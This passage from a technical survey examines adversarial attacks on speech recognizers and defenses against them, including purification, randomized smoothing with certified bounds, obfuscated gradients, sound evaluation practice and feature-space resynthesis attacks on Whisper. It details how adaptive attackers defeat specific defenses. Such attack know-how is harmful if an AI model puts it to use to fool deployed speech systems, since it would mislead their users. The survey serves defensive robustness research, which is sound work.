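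Prescott and colleagues therefore replaced the nearest codebook entry with a weighted average of the entries, which has a useful gradient. The weight of an entry e for a vector r is proportional to exp(−‖r − e‖² / τ). With entries at 0 and 1 and a value of 0.4, a τ of 1 gives an average of 0.45, a τ of 0.1 gives 0.12, and the real codec gives 0. The attack gradually lowers τ, so its gradients reflect the real codec more closely. It caused far more errors when the codec used a small or moderate number of codebooks, and largely removed the apparent advantage of a moderate number. The researchers did not tune τ for each codec, so a stronger attack may exist.

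### Retraining on what people can hear

*Dompteur*, described earlier, filters out inaudible sound and trains a Kaldi recognizer on what is left. Attacks that accounted for the filter still succeeded at its milder settings.

The gradient through this filter is simple because the filter either keeps or deletes each part of the spectrogram, and the attacker keeps or deletes the same parts of the gradient. Even so, the attack's success depended on its step size. With the filter's threshold raised by 9 dB, Eisenhofer and colleagues found between 4 and 23 successful attacks with any one step size, but 27 when they combined four step sizes. A defense tested with a single setting could look much stronger than it is.

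Removing masked sounds made attacks louder, but restricting the recognizer to a narrower range of frequencies did not, because the attacker moved the noise into the remaining frequencies. In a listening test with 355 people, participants clearly distinguished attacks on the filtered recognizer from the original recordings.

### Changing how the recognizer runs

Two other defenses leave the audio unchanged and alter how the recognizer processes it. *Chunking Defense for Adversarial Attacks on ASR* (Shao, Villalba and colleagues, 2022) splits the recording into short chunks that the neural network processes separately, which prevents noise in one chunk from influencing the output for another. This suits recognizers that already transcribe live speech piece by piece. The paper's streaming CTC model had a WER of 3.5% on test-clean with the full recording as context and 5.9% with only 0.16 seconds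 of upcoming audio.

A 500-step PGD attack with a limit of 0.1, computed on whole recordings, gave a target WER of 19.0% without chunking and 61.1% with the shortest chunks. When the attacker used the same chunk length as the defender, target WER fell to between 13% and 21%. A defender can choose the length at random, but an attacker who always used the longest chunks still averaged a target WER of 24.8% across four lengths. Shao and colleagues did not test noise optimized for all the lengths together. Chunking also did not recover the words well, since even the shortest chunks lowered ground-truth WER only from 87% to 61% against a quieter 500-step attack that ignored chunking.

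*Precision-Varying Prediction (PVP)* varies how the recognizer rounds numbers. For each recording, it picks one of three number formats at random, one 32-bit and two 16-bit. This barely changes clean WER for most models. Attacks computed for one format often fail in another, but the random choice matches the attacker's format a third of the time. Under the Carlini and Wagner attack on English speech, the recognizer still output the attacker's exact sentence in 34% to 73% of cases.

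The three formats can also be used to detect attacks by flagging audio whose transcripts disagree. This worked well on some models, with an AUC of up to 0.98, but an adaptive attacker who optimized the noise for all three formats succeeded every time. The AUC fell to just below 0.5, and the segmental SNR was only 1 to 2 dB lower than for attacks that ignored the defense. When the detector also measured the recognizer's uncertainty in each format, the attacker could still evade it, but only with noise about as loud as the speech.

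### Compared with adversarial training

Purification doesn't clearly preserve accuracy on clean speech better than adversarial training does. The vocoder with noise-augmented training raised clean WER by 0.8 points on the Transformer but by 6.1 on DeepSpeech 2, and two diffusion steps lowered DeepSpeech's character accuracy by 13 to 21 points. By comparison, standard adversarial fine-tuning raised the clean WER of Nafez and colleagues' Polish Whisper model by 3.3 points. Varying the numerical precision barely reduces clean accuracy, but adaptive attackers defeated this defense with little extra noise.

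Adversarial training takes a lot of computation once but adds none to each transcription, whereas a purifier has to process every recording. Mel reconstruction took 0.6 seconds per recording on a processor, compared with 2.5 seconds for DeepSpeech itself. *WaveGuard* also has to run the recognizer twice, though it can do so in parallel. Kühne and colleagues needed 1.7 seconds on a consumer GPU to run one diffusion step on a sentence of six to seven seconds. Nafez and colleagues' whole adversarial fine-tuning run took about 21 hours on a different GPU. In the same time, Kühne and colleagues' GPU could purify only about 80 hours of speech with one diffusion step.

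Cleaning the audio only partly removes the need to retrain the recognizer. The vocoder recovered the most words when the recognizer had been trained on noise, and *Dompteur* needs a recognizer trained on filtered audio. Joshi and colleagues' denoiser withstood adaptive attacks only after it was trained together with the recognizer, which is a form of adversarial training.

A purifier doesn't need examples of attacks, but its best settings depend on how strong the attack is. Against ten steps of PGD with a perturbation limit of 0.002, AudioPure was most accurate with one diffusion step, at 94%, compared with 84% for five steps. When the limit was 0.016, accuracy was 0% with one step and 69% with five. Developers therefore have to guess how strong the attack will be when they choose the number of diffusion steps, as they do when they choose ε for adversarial training, but they can change the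 number of steps later without retraining the model.

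## Randomized smoothing and what it can certify for a transcript

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) points out that testing an adversarially trained model can show only that a particular attack found no harmful perturbation. Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of the input, runs the model on each copy and combines the outputs. For a classifier, a theorem then guarantees that sufficiently small changes to the input cannot alter the result. Transcripts are harder to combine than class labels, and the guarantee for them is much weaker.

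### Smoothing a classifier

Suppose a model that recognizes single-word commands outputs "yes" for 90% of the noisy copies of a recording, so the smoothed model outputs "yes". An attacker who adds a perturbation δ shifts every noisy copy by δ. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the copies before and after it are distributed almost identically, and the share of "yes" cannot fall far. If the share was p and the noise has standard deviation σ in every sample, the new share is at least

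Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂ / σ )

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. With σ at 0.02 and p at 0.9, a perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.01 leaves "yes" with at least 78% of the votes. The bound falls to 50% at a norm of 0.0256, and beyond that the attacker might be able to change the answer. In general, the answer cannot change for any perturbation with an L2 norm below

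R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) )

where p₁ is the probability of the most common class and p₂ that of the runner-up.

The theorem holds for any network and covers every perturbation smaller than R, including those an adaptive attacker computes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that nobody can certify a larger radius from these two probabilities alone. Their best ImageNet classifier for perturbations with an L2 norm below 0.5 was provably correct on 49% of images under any such perturbation, and correct on 67% of unaltered images.

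### Why whole sentences cannot be put to a vote

Olivier and Raj adapted randomized smoothing to DeepSpeech 2 and the Espresso Transformer in *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition*. Even with their most stable models and noise 15 dB below the speech, 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, so none had a majority.

At a noise level of 0.01, DeepSpeech 2 gets 27% of words wrong. If errors were independent, it would transcribe a 20-word sentence entirely correctly in about one of every 540 noisy copies. By this rough estimate, finding the most common transcript would take thousands of runs.

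With CTC models, the system can instead average the scores at each frame and decode once, because every noisy copy produces the same number of frames. *Mel Frequency Spectral Domain Defenses against Adversarial Attacks on Speech Recognition Systems* (2022) describes smoothing this way. This averaging helped only slightly in Olivier and Raj's experiments. They warn that an attack can produce extremely large scores, so a few badly affected copies could dominate the average.

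### Voting word by word

Their solution was ROVER, which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine the outputs of different recognizers. ROVER takes one transcript as a base and aligns the others with it one at a time, using the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions. It then picks the most frequent entry at each position, where an entry can also be a missing word. Suppose the speaker says "please open the front door" and three noisy copies give these transcripts:

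| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy 1 | please | open | a | front | door |
| Copy 2 | please | open | the | font | door |
| Copy 3 | (missing) | open | the | front | door |
| Vote | please | open | the | front | door |

Each copy has one error, or a WER of 20%, but the vote is correct. A vote on whole sentences would have been a three-way tie. But ROVER can only remove errors that differ between copies. If an attack makes most of the copies output "back" instead of "front", the vote will output "back" too.

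Voting also works better when each transcript is fairly accurate, so Olivier and Raj tried two ways to help the recognizer cope with the noise. They either fine-tuned it on noisy speech for one pass through the data or put a classical noise-reduction filter in front of it, which requires no retraining. The table gives WERs on test-clean with no attack. Without added noise, DeepSpeech 2 had a WER of 9.7% and the Transformer 5.7%.

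| Recognizer and method | Noise level 0.01 | Noise level 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSpeech 2, one noisy copy | 27% | 63% |
| Majority vote on 100 sentences | 27% | 69% |
| Average of 100 sets of scores | 25% | 62% |
| ROVER with 16 copies | 20% | 50% |
| Filter, ROVER | 14% | 26% |
| Fine-tuning, one noisy copy | 11% | 16% |
| Fine-tuning, ROVER | 9% | 12% |
| Transformer, filter, ROVER | 8.1% | 15% |

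Fine-tuning produced most of the reduction in errors, and ROVER then removed between a fifth and a quarter of those that remained. Using 32 copies instead of 16 did not improve the results further, and ROVER's running time grows faster than the number of copies.

(The paper's description of the experiments gives noise levels of 0.1 and 0.2, but its tables use 0.01 and 0.02. The smaller values must be right, because they give SNRs of 14 and 8 dB on the reference utterance, in line with those the paper reports.)

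### What a targeted attack had to spend

Olivier and Raj attacked 100 recordings with the Carlini and Wagner method, using three fixed target sentences of different lengths. Their adaptive attack averaged gradients over 16 noisy copies at every step, as attackers do when the audio must work in many rooms, and treated the filter as leaving the audio unchanged. The attack could add unlimited noise, so SNR is again the main measure.

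| Defense of DeepSpeech 2 | Clean WER | Target WER | SNR the attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 0% | 27 dB |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 3% | 16 dB |
| Fine-tuning and ROVER, noise 0.01 | 11% | 8% | 14 dB |
| Filter and ROVER, noise 0.01 | 17% | 4% | 10 dB |
| Fine-tuning and ROVER, noise 0.02 | 14% | 6% | 8 dB |
| Filter and ROVER, noise 0.02 | 31% | 6% | 5 dB |

In every case, the model transcribed nearly all of the attacker's target sentence, and WER against the true transcript was 100%. But with fine-tuning and a noise level of 0.02, the attack needed a perturbation with about nine times the amplitude that worked against the undefended model. At 8 dB, any listener would hear it. On the reference utterance, the perturbation was about as strong as the noise added by the defense, at noise levels of both 0.01 and 0.02.

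Smoothing looks less impressive next to MP3 compression, which already forced the attacker down to 16 dB and raised clean WER by only one point. At a noise level of 0.01, smoothing gained just 2 dB more. (Another table in the paper gives this version a clean WER of 9% instead of 11% on the same 100 recordings, so its cost in accuracy is also uncertain.)

The filter forced the attacker to use louder noise than fine-tuning did, but left the recognizer less accurate. Part of this advantage may be an artifact, because the attacker had only approximate gradients for the filter.

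In further tests, fine-tuning on noise without adding any during recognition lowered the attack's SNR from 27 to 19 dB at a noise level of 0.01 and to 15 dB at 0.02. Adding noise during recognition as well lowered it to 14 and 8 dB, respectively. ROVER did not change these figures, so it made transcripts of clean speech more accurate but did not increase resistance to the attack.

### Untargeted attacks

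Smoothing protected the original words much less well. The next table gives ground-truth WERs under 50-step PGD at different SNR limits. Olivier and Raj capped WER at 100%.

| Defense of DeepSpeech 2 | No attack | 35 dB | 30 dB | 25 dB | 20 dB | 15 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 63% | 89% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 compression | 9% | 59% | 71% | 79% | 100% | 100% |
| Fine-tuning and ROVER, noise 0.01 | 9% | 31% | 43% | 59% | 81% | 100% |
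| Fine-tuning and ROVER, noise 0.02 | 14% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 77% | 100% |
| Filter and ROVER, noise 0.01 | 20% | 34% | 46% | 60% | 70% | 92% |

The defense halved the error rate at 35 and 30 dB, improving on both the undefended model and MP3 compression, but at 30 dB the best version still got 43% of words wrong. The paper concludes that smoothing succeeds against all attacks with inaudible distortion. This is fair for targeted attacks, which needed obvious noise, but not for untargeted ones, because the paper estimates that noise becomes hard to hear at 20 to 25 dB, and noise at 30 dB is quieter than that.

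Doubling the defender's noise from 0.01 to 0.02 made the attacker's targeted noise twice as loud but hardly changed the results here. A developer who mainly wants usable transcripts therefore has little reason to accept the higher clean WER.

An appendix reports results for a non-adaptive attack, which uses the gradient from a single noisy copy instead of averaging 16. WER was 29% at 35 dB, 39% at 30 dB and 54% at 25 dB, compared with 34%, 46% and 60% under the adaptive attack, which uses averaging. Testing only the non-adaptive attack would therefore have understated WER by five to seven percentage points. The paper labels both sets of results as the fine-tuned model at a noise level of 0.02, but the adaptive figures exactly match those of the filter at 0.01.

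This gap is small compared with the one Żelasko and colleagues found when their attacker gained access to the vocoder's gradients. Olivier and Raj take the results as a sign that the robustness is genuine and does not come from obscuring the gradients the attacker uses. The comparison only partly supports this, because an attacker could average more than 16 copies or run more than 50 steps.

### A guarantee for one noisy transcript

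The theorem for classifiers applies to transcripts once the output is reduced to a yes-or-no question. Choose a sentence s, such as the voted transcript, and a threshold k. For each noisy copy, ask whether the WER between its transcript and s is below k. Olivier and Raj proved that if

P( WER(f(x), s) < k ) ≥ p, with p > 0.5

then for every perturbation δ with ‖δ‖₂ < R,

P( WER(f(x + δ), s) < k ) > 0.5, where R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(1 − p) )

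Here f includes the random noise, so its output varies from run to run.

With σ at 0.02 and p at 0.9, R is 0.0256. The ten-second reference utterance has a norm of 20, so the guarantee covers perturbations at least 58 dB below the speech. A perturbation of norm R spread evenly over the utterance changes each sample by about two of the smallest steps in a 16-bit file. The targeted attack on the undefended DeepSpeech 2 used noise with 35 times this amplitude.

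Raising p helps little. The defender can't measure p exactly, so they have to run many noisy copies and compute a value that p almost certainly exceeds. The table shows the best case, in which every copy passes the test, with σ = 0.02 and 99.9% confidence.

| Noisy copies | Value of p they can prove | R | SNR on the reference utterance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.649 | 0.008 | 68 dB |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 0.049 | 52 dB |
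| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 0.064 | 50 dB |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 0.087 | 47 dB |

Olivier and Raj proved the theorem but certified no transcripts, because they could not run ten thousand noisy copies of a recording on their GPU in reasonable time. For a ten-second recording, that many copies amount to 28 hours of audio. Faster hardware would solve that problem, but it would not make the guarantee much more useful, because covering noise at 27 dB would require the chance of failure on a noisy copy to be about 1 in 10^435.

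The guarantee weakens relative to the speech as a recording gets longer, because R depends only on σ and p while the norm of the speech grows with its length. With the same σ and p, a one-second command at the same level would have a guarantee down to 48 dB instead of 58. This problem is less severe for images. Cohen and colleagues observe that a higher-resolution image tolerates more noise because it shows the same object in more detail. A longer recording usually contains more words instead, and each is as easily damaged as before.

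The theorem also guarantees only that a single noisy transcript will probably stay close to s. It does not cover the output of the ROVER vote, which may be a sentence that none of the copies produced. With k at 20%, one word in ten may still change, and that word could be "not". The theorem does not require s to be correct either, so it can certify a wrong transcript as stable.

### Certifying the output itself

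In *Center Smoothing*, Kumar and Goldstein (2021) offer a guarantee for the final output of models that produce structured results, such as images or text. Their method needs a distance between outputs, which for transcripts could be the number of word edits needed to turn one into the other. It runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and returns the output with the smallest median distance to the rest.

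The proof compares the noisy outputs before and after an attack. Suppose that, even under the worst allowed perturbation, more than half of the outputs stay within a distance r of the original central output. More than half also lie within r of the new central output. These two majorities must share at least one output, so the two central outputs are at most 2r apart. The practical method only approximates the center, so the guarantee becomes 3r.

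With Kumar and Goldstein's usual settings, smoothing can guarantee that a perturbation with an L2 norm of up to 0.02, equal to σ, changes the final transcript by at most six words. This requires about 87% of the noisy transcripts of the unaltered recording to lie within two word edits of the central one. The guarantee is weak for a short sentence, and on the reference utterance it covers only noise at 60 dB or quieter.

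Because the method chooses one of the existing transcripts, it also can't combine them into a better one, as ROVER can. In the front-door example, every pair of transcripts differs by two edits, so the method would return one of the three, including its error. Kumar and Goldstein tested the method on images but not on speech. They normally used 10,000 copies to produce each output and a million to certify it. Olivier and Raj mention that the method might give a tighter bound than their own, but they leave the question open.

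No study from 2022 to 2026 seems to have certified the transcripts of a full speech recognizer. In *Representation Matters in Randomized Smoothing for Audio Classification*, Park, Chaudhari and colleagues (2026) still cite the 2021 paper for speech recognition. They certified a classifier with 12 classes of spoken commands. At a noise level of 0.02, the classifier was correct with a nonzero certified radius on 92% of clips, and the median radius was the largest they could certify with 10,000 noisy copies. That radius covers only perturbations at least 66 dB quieter than the speech, because they had scaled the clips to an RMS level of about 1, which made the smoothing noise very faint by comparison.

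A certified radius is hard to interpret without knowing how loud the recording is and where the defender added the noise. Like a fixed L∞ limit, a fixed radius covers less noise relative to the speech when the recording is louder. If the defender adds noise to spectral features instead of the waveform, the guarantee covers changes to those features, which don't translate directly into changes an attacker could make to the audio.

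### Noise in proportion to what speech can hide

White noise is equally strong at all frequencies, but an attacker who uses masking puts more noise where the speech is loud. Mendes and Hogan (2020), in *Defending Against Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples Using Proportional Additive Gaussian Noise*, put the defender's noise in the same regions. They compute the masking threshold θ at each frequency and moment and raise the sound's magnitude there by a random amount with mean 3kθ and standard deviation kθ. When k is 1/6, nearly all the added values lie between zero and the threshold.

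They tested this on Lingvo against the masked attack by Qin and colleagues, and compared it with MP3 compression and with rounding samples to multiples of 256.

| Defense | Clean WER | Ground-truth WER | Target WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| MP3 compression | 6.4% | 14.6% | 132.4% |
| Rounding | 4.9% | 10.0% | 134.6% |
| Proportional noise | 3.1% | 19.4% | 135.3% |

Proportional noise did the least harm to clean speech but recovered the fewest of the original words. Results depended heavily on the amount of noise. Over a range of lower noise levels, the attacked recordings produced no transcript, so the defense blocked the attacker's sentence but did not recover what the speaker said.

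Mendes and Hogan expected randomness to make their defense harder to bypass than compression or rounding, but they did not test an adaptive attack. An attacker could average gradients over the random noise, or use louder noise outside the masked regions, though listeners would then hear it. Their system makes only one noisy copy of each recording, so it cannot take a vote across copies and offers no guarantee.

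*Psychoacoustically Aligned Latent Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness of Full-Duplex Speech-to-Speech Dialogue Models* (Shamsaie and Modarressi, 2026) gives better evidence for shaping the noise, though in a different kind of speech model, one that listens and replies in speech. During training, the defense adds noise shaped by the masking threshold to the audio and further noise to the model's internal representation of it, and the model learns to respond as it would without the noise. The deployed model runs once, with no added noise. An adaptive attacker using masked perturbations forced a chosen reply in 8.3% of trials, compared with 91.7% for the undefended model. Leaving out the masking-shaped noise raised the rate to 14.9%.

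### Compared with adversarial training

The same study comes closest to directly comparing smoothing and adversarial training on speech. The table shows how often the attacker could force a chosen reply, and the WER of the model's spoken replies without an attack.

| Defense | Attack success | Clean WER |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.7% | 7.4% |
| Training on white noise | 41.5% | 8.3% |
| Smoothing after Olivier and Raj | 28.9% | 9.8% |
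| PGD adversarial training | 19.4% | 8.9% |
| Training on shaped noise | 8.3% | 7.7% |

Adversarial training beat ordinary smoothing on both measures. Training on shaped noise did better still and took 1.4 times as long as normal training, compared with 3.4 times for ten-step PGD. This ranking may not hold for a recognizer, where an attacker may only want to make the transcript wrong. Nobody seems to have adversarially trained and smoothed the same recognizer. The results of Joshi and colleagues and of Olivier and Raj cannot show whether the ranking holds, because their undefended models already differed greatly in how much noise a targeted attack needed.

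Smoothing takes less computation than adversarial training when the model is trained, but more each time it is used. Suppose a developer fine-tunes a recognizer for one pass through 960 hours of speech. PGD-7 needs seven more gradient computations per recording than training on random noise. If each takes three times as long as a transcription, the extra work equals transcribing about 20,000 hours of speech. Smoothing with 16 copies adds 15 transcriptions to every recording, so it requires more total computation than PGD-7 after about 1,350 hours of speech. A busy call center could transcribe that much in a day, though a private user might never reach it. Running the 16 copies in one batch keeps the delay short but does not reduce the computation.

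Unlike adversarial training, randomized smoothing can prove robustness to perturbations that developers did not try, but so far only to ones far quieter than real attacks. When Shamsaie and Modarressi combined 1,000 noisy runs of their model, the guarantee covered only perturbations at least roughly 26 dB below the masking threshold, while their attacks ranged from 20 dB below it to the threshold itself. The 26 dB figure depends on an estimate of how strongly the encoder reacts to changes in the audio, so the proof covers only the model's internal representation.

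Developers can also combine adversarial training with smoothing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) attacks the smoothed classifier during training, so that it labels more noisy copies correctly for inputs near the original. This raised the share of ImageNet images with a proven correct answer at an L2 limit of 0.5 from 49% to 56%. Such training could also raise p for a speech recognizer, but even if p were so close to 1 that the difference was barely detectable with a million copies, the guarantee for the reference utterance would still be 47 dB.

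## Attacks outside the perturbations used in training

A defended recognizer can do well in tests and still fail against a real attacker. The test attack may have been too weak to find harmful perturbations within the budget, in which case the published error rate is wrong. The attacker may also change the audio in a way that the budget excludes, for example by adding a clip before the speech. The published rate may then be right but doesn't apply to that attacker.

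Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) argue in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that if a developer claims robustness to perturbations with an L2 norm of up to 1.5, an attack under some other limit is useful research but not "a break of the defense". They admit that norm limits match real threats poorly, but recommend working with them because they are precise enough to test and a model that fails under them will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

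Jati, Hsu and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense Strategies for Deep Speaker Recognition Systems*, trained a network to identify which of 251 people was speaking, using PGD-10 adversarial training with an L∞ limit of 0.002. Its accuracy was 92% on clean audio, 43% under PGD-100 with the same limit, and 9% under a Carlini and Wagner attack that minimizes the L2 norm. They suspect that training with an L∞ limit doesn't protect against L2 attacks, though the cause of a failure can be hard to determine from results like these.

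Another possible explanation is that PGD-100 missed noise that fit almost entirely within the L∞ limit. Jati and colleagues report an average SNR of about 75 dB for this attack, and noise that faint could change at most three samples of the ten-second reference utterance by 0.002 or more. But the 75 dB may describe attacks on the undefended network, and the trained one may have needed much louder noise. Without knowing how loud the noise was on the trained network, we can't rule out either explanation for the 9%.

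### Gradients that mislead the attacker

A test attack can be weak even with thousands of steps if the gradients it follows are useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defenses for image classifiers accepted that year at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Seven of them relied on useless gradients. PGD failed against these seven because the gradients did not lead it to the harmful perturbations that existed. The paper's better attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially.

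Rounding can remove the gradient, random changes to the input can make it unreliable, and a very long chain of computation can make it shrink to almost nothing or explode. Attackers can get around rounding with approximate gradients and random changes with averaged gradients, as described earlier for purifiers.

One of the seven defenses also shows how useless gradients can weaken adversarial training. It encoded each pixel's brightness as a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels, 0.66 became 1111110000. A tiny change in brightness usually leaves the row the same, which gives the attacker no gradient. The developers trained their model on an attack they had designed for this encoding and measured 80% accuracy under that attack. Athalye and colleagues computed gradients through a smooth approximation of the encoding, and accuracy fell to 30%. Ordinary PGD training without the encoding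 kept 47%. The developers' attack was too weak for training on it to make the model robust to stronger attacks.

Perturbations transferred from another model had already lowered accuracy to 67%, which was lower than the developers' own white-box attack had brought it. This was a warning sign, because an attacker with full access can also use transferred perturbations, so a white-box attack should do at least as much damage.

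The same sign appears in Huq and colleagues' results for a speech recognizer trained with feature scattering, which finds perturbations without using the transcript. White-box PGD-100 gave it a WER of 47.6%, but PGD perturbations transferred from a different model gave 58.7%. With ordinary training, the white-box attack did far more damage than the transferred one, as expected. Unless the paper contains a misprint, feature scattering probably left the recognizer with misleading gradients, so its white-box results overstate its robustness.

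A study of speaker recognition supports this suspicion. Pal, Jati and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial defense for deep speaker recognition using hybrid adversarial training*, also trained a network with feature scattering. The network was 96.5% accurate under the 40-step version of the attack used in training. Within the same L∞ limit, accuracy fell to 53.2% under PGD-40 and 32.5% under an attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss. Testing with only the training attack would have greatly overstated the network's robustness.

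Athalye and colleagues list other signs of useless gradients. One-step attacks may beat longer ones, random noise may cause errors that PGD misses, a larger perturbation budget may not produce more errors, or an attack with an unlimited budget may still fail. They found no such problem with ordinary PGD adversarial training on images. But Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that a defense can avoid all of these signs and still have obfuscated gradients.

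### What a sound test reports

A result is hard to interpret without knowing what the attacker knew. Carlini and colleagues assume that the attacker knows everything about the defense except the new random numbers the defense draws for each input. They think tests with attackers unaware of the defense have very limited use.

The attack should also run until more steps no longer help. Doubling the number of steps is a simple check. In Jati and colleagues' experiments, accuracy was about 48% under PGD-10, 45% under PGD-20 and 43% under PGD-100, so the attack had nearly reached its limit. Attacks on transcripts should be checked separately, since on Joshi and colleagues' hybrid recognizer seven steps were far too few to produce a target sentence and 500 often produced most of it. Athalye and colleagues reject counting a slow attack as a success for the defense, since a model that takes ten seconds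 to attack is no more robust than one that takes one second.

Testing with several attacks helps only if the attacks work differently. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) notes that attacks closely related to PGD rarely give very different results. Huq and colleagues' best recognizer had a WER between 35.1% and 35.4% under all four of their white-box attacks. These similar results are weak evidence of robustness because all four attacks follow the same kind of gradient.

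Researchers who test a model against several attacks should score each recording by the attack that damages it most, instead of averaging each attack separately. Suppose one attack gives WERs of 100% and 0% on two equally long recordings, and another gives 0% and 100%. Each attack averages 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them for each recording gets a WER of 100% on both.

Comparisons between defenses need the same perturbation budget, and preferably a range of budgets that continues until every defense fails. If the attack has no limit on noise level, the useful figure is how loud the noise had to be for the attack to succeed.

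For speech, evaluators must also choose which sentences to use as targets. It is usually harder to make a model output longer and less natural sentences, so a defense tested only on those may look stronger than it is. Carlini and colleagues recommend testing with both targeted and untargeted attacks. Athalye and colleagues consider resistance to untargeted attacks harder to show, which is consistent with the many speech defenses that blocked the attacker's sentence but still transcribed the speaker's words incorrectly.

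A test with more recordings can detect rarer failures. If no attack succeeds, a test with 1,000 recordings can rule out success rates above about 0.3%, while one with 100 can only rule out rates above about 3%. The recordings should also come from many speakers.

### Changing speech features instead of samples

Adversarial training usually adds noise to the waveform, but the attack in *Beyond Waveform Robustness* changes features of the speech instead. A self-supervised encoder turns the recording into features that describe its sounds, the attacker changes these features slightly, and a vocoder generates new audio from them. The attacker looks for changes that make the correct transcript less likely on a public recognizer, while keeping the overall change to no more than a tenth of the features' size and discouraging audible artifacts.

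The researchers attacked 999 LibriSpeech test recordings. They computed every attack on the ordinary Whisper small model, then fed the audio to defended versions of the same model. Four of these were adversarially trained, one of them with the usual cross-entropy loss. Judging by the names and citations of the other three, one focused on the decoder's path through the sentence, one gave extra weight to recordings the model only just gets right, and one used perturbations that still work when the audio shifts. The table gives WERs. VMI-FGSM is an iterative form of FGSM designed to transfer between models, and the muting clip is the kind that makes Whisper output nothing.

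| Defense | No attack | PGD | VMI-FGSM | Muting clip | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8% | 61.1% | 78.8% | 99.5% | 75.4% |
| Adversarial training, cross-entropy | 5.7% | 8.7% | 30.3% | 6.1% | 71.3% |
| Adversarial training, decoding trajectory | 5.7% | 8.1% | 30.9% | 6.1% | 67.2% |
| Adversarial training, margin weighting | 5.9% | 9.6% | 34.5% | 5.9% | 70.6% |
| Adversarial training, translation-invariant | 5.8% | 9.8% | 39.1% | 6.0% | 70.6% |
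| Low-pass filter | 6.5% | 16.3% | 42.0% | 7.5% | 68.4% |
| WaveGuard | 6.8% | 15.5% | 55.4% | 7.6% | 57.0% |
| AudioPure | 6.2% | 8.4% | 42.4% | 6.8% | 70.9% |
| PVP with voting | 4.8% | 45.6% | 78.3% | 79.5% | 78.6% |

Most defenses barely weakened the feature attack, although it was not the strongest attack on the undefended model. Adversarial training with cross-entropy lowered WER by 52 points under PGD and 93 points under the muting clip, but by only 4 points under the feature attack.

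Results for Mandarin were similar. With adversarial training, the character error rate under the feature attack was 65% to 67%, compared with 72% for the undefended model. VMI-FGSM reached 31% to 40% on the trained models. (The Mandarin results for AudioPure look unreliable, since its error rate is 27.7% on clean recordings but 6.0% on recordings with a muting clip.)

Vocoder output can itself cause recognition errors, so the researchers also ran the same process without the part of the objective that attacks the transcript. WER was 6.6%, so nearly all the errors came from the deliberate changes to the features. They don't report this control separately for the adversarially trained versions. Those versions may make somewhat more errors on generated speech, but this is unlikely to explain a jump from 6% to 71%.

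### What the low error rates under PGD mean

The 8.7% under PGD and 6.1% under the muting clip show that adversarial training blocked attacks computed on the undefended model. They are not evidence of white-box robustness, because an attacker with access to the adversarially trained model could compute new noise or a new clip for it. An attacker without that access can train a similar model and compute the attack on that. The recognizers that Nafez and colleagues defended made many more errors under noise computed on similar models trained this way than under noise computed on the public model.

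The PGD attack also seems to have been weak. It used 50 steps and an L∞ limit of 0.02, which allows noise at about 8 dB on the reference utterance, but it raised the WER of the model it was computed on to only 61.1%. Prescott and colleagues reached 76.8% on the smaller Whisper base model with 100 steps and a quarter of that limit. The comparison is rough because the models differ, but a stronger PGD attack would probably have raised the undefended model's WER further.

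VMI-FGSM is a better point of comparison for the feature attack than PGD, since its developers designed it to transfer. On the model trained with cross-entropy, the feature attack beat VMI-FGSM by 41 points and PGD by 63. Even 41 points is a large difference between attacks with the same access. The feature attack didn't use the trained models either, so its 71.3% is not a worst case, and an adaptive version could presumably do more damage.

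The researchers chose each attack's settings by how much they affected the undefended model, while requiring minimum scores on three automatic measures of speech quality. This is a reasonable way to compare attacks that have no common norm. However, the researchers do not state the budget used in adversarial training, and the PGD noise may have been louder than anything the models had trained on. Even the PGD results therefore don't show how robust the models were within the training budget.

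### Whether resynthesized speech is a small change

The feature attack replaces the whole recording, so by the usual measures it is too large a change for training on small perturbations to be expected to stop it. But a vocoder can shift the phase of a sound, which moves the peaks and troughs of the waveform without necessarily changing what people hear. If it turned a steady tone upside down, for example, the difference from the original would have twice the tone's amplitude. That is an SNR of −6 dB, although the two tones sound the same.

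But developers set a budget mainly to keep the words, and usually the sound, the same for human listeners. By that standard, the attack made only a small change. Volunteers who transcribed the altered recordings had a WER of 5.5%. Ten listeners each compared 100 pairs of original and altered recordings and found 86% of the pairs indistinguishable. When they heard altered recordings alone, they noticed no significant distortion in 92% of them.

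These figures are hard to interpret because the study doesn't report human WER for the original recordings or how often listeners heard a difference between two identical clips. In Qin and colleagues' older study, listeners called identical recordings identical only 85% of the time, so 86% may be close to the best possible score, though the listeners and instructions were different. Automatic quality scores also fell only slightly. One of them, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.71 for the originals, 3.53 for the feature attack and 3.09 for PGD.

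Resynthesis doesn't guarantee good sound. Jin and colleagues' attack applies one precomputed change to the internal representation of every recording, and 49 people rated the results 2.91 out of 5 on average. Comparable attacks that add noise to the waveform scored lower, between 1.16 and 1.56, but many listeners would probably still have noticed something wrong with the resynthesized audio. The newer attack may sound more natural because it tailors the change to each recording.

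The human results therefore address only part of the objection, because the feature attack doesn't disprove a claim of robustness within an L∞ limit. The attack does show that such a limit excludes audio that people hear as nearly the same speech, and that adversarial training's protection against transferred noise mostly didn't extend to that audio.

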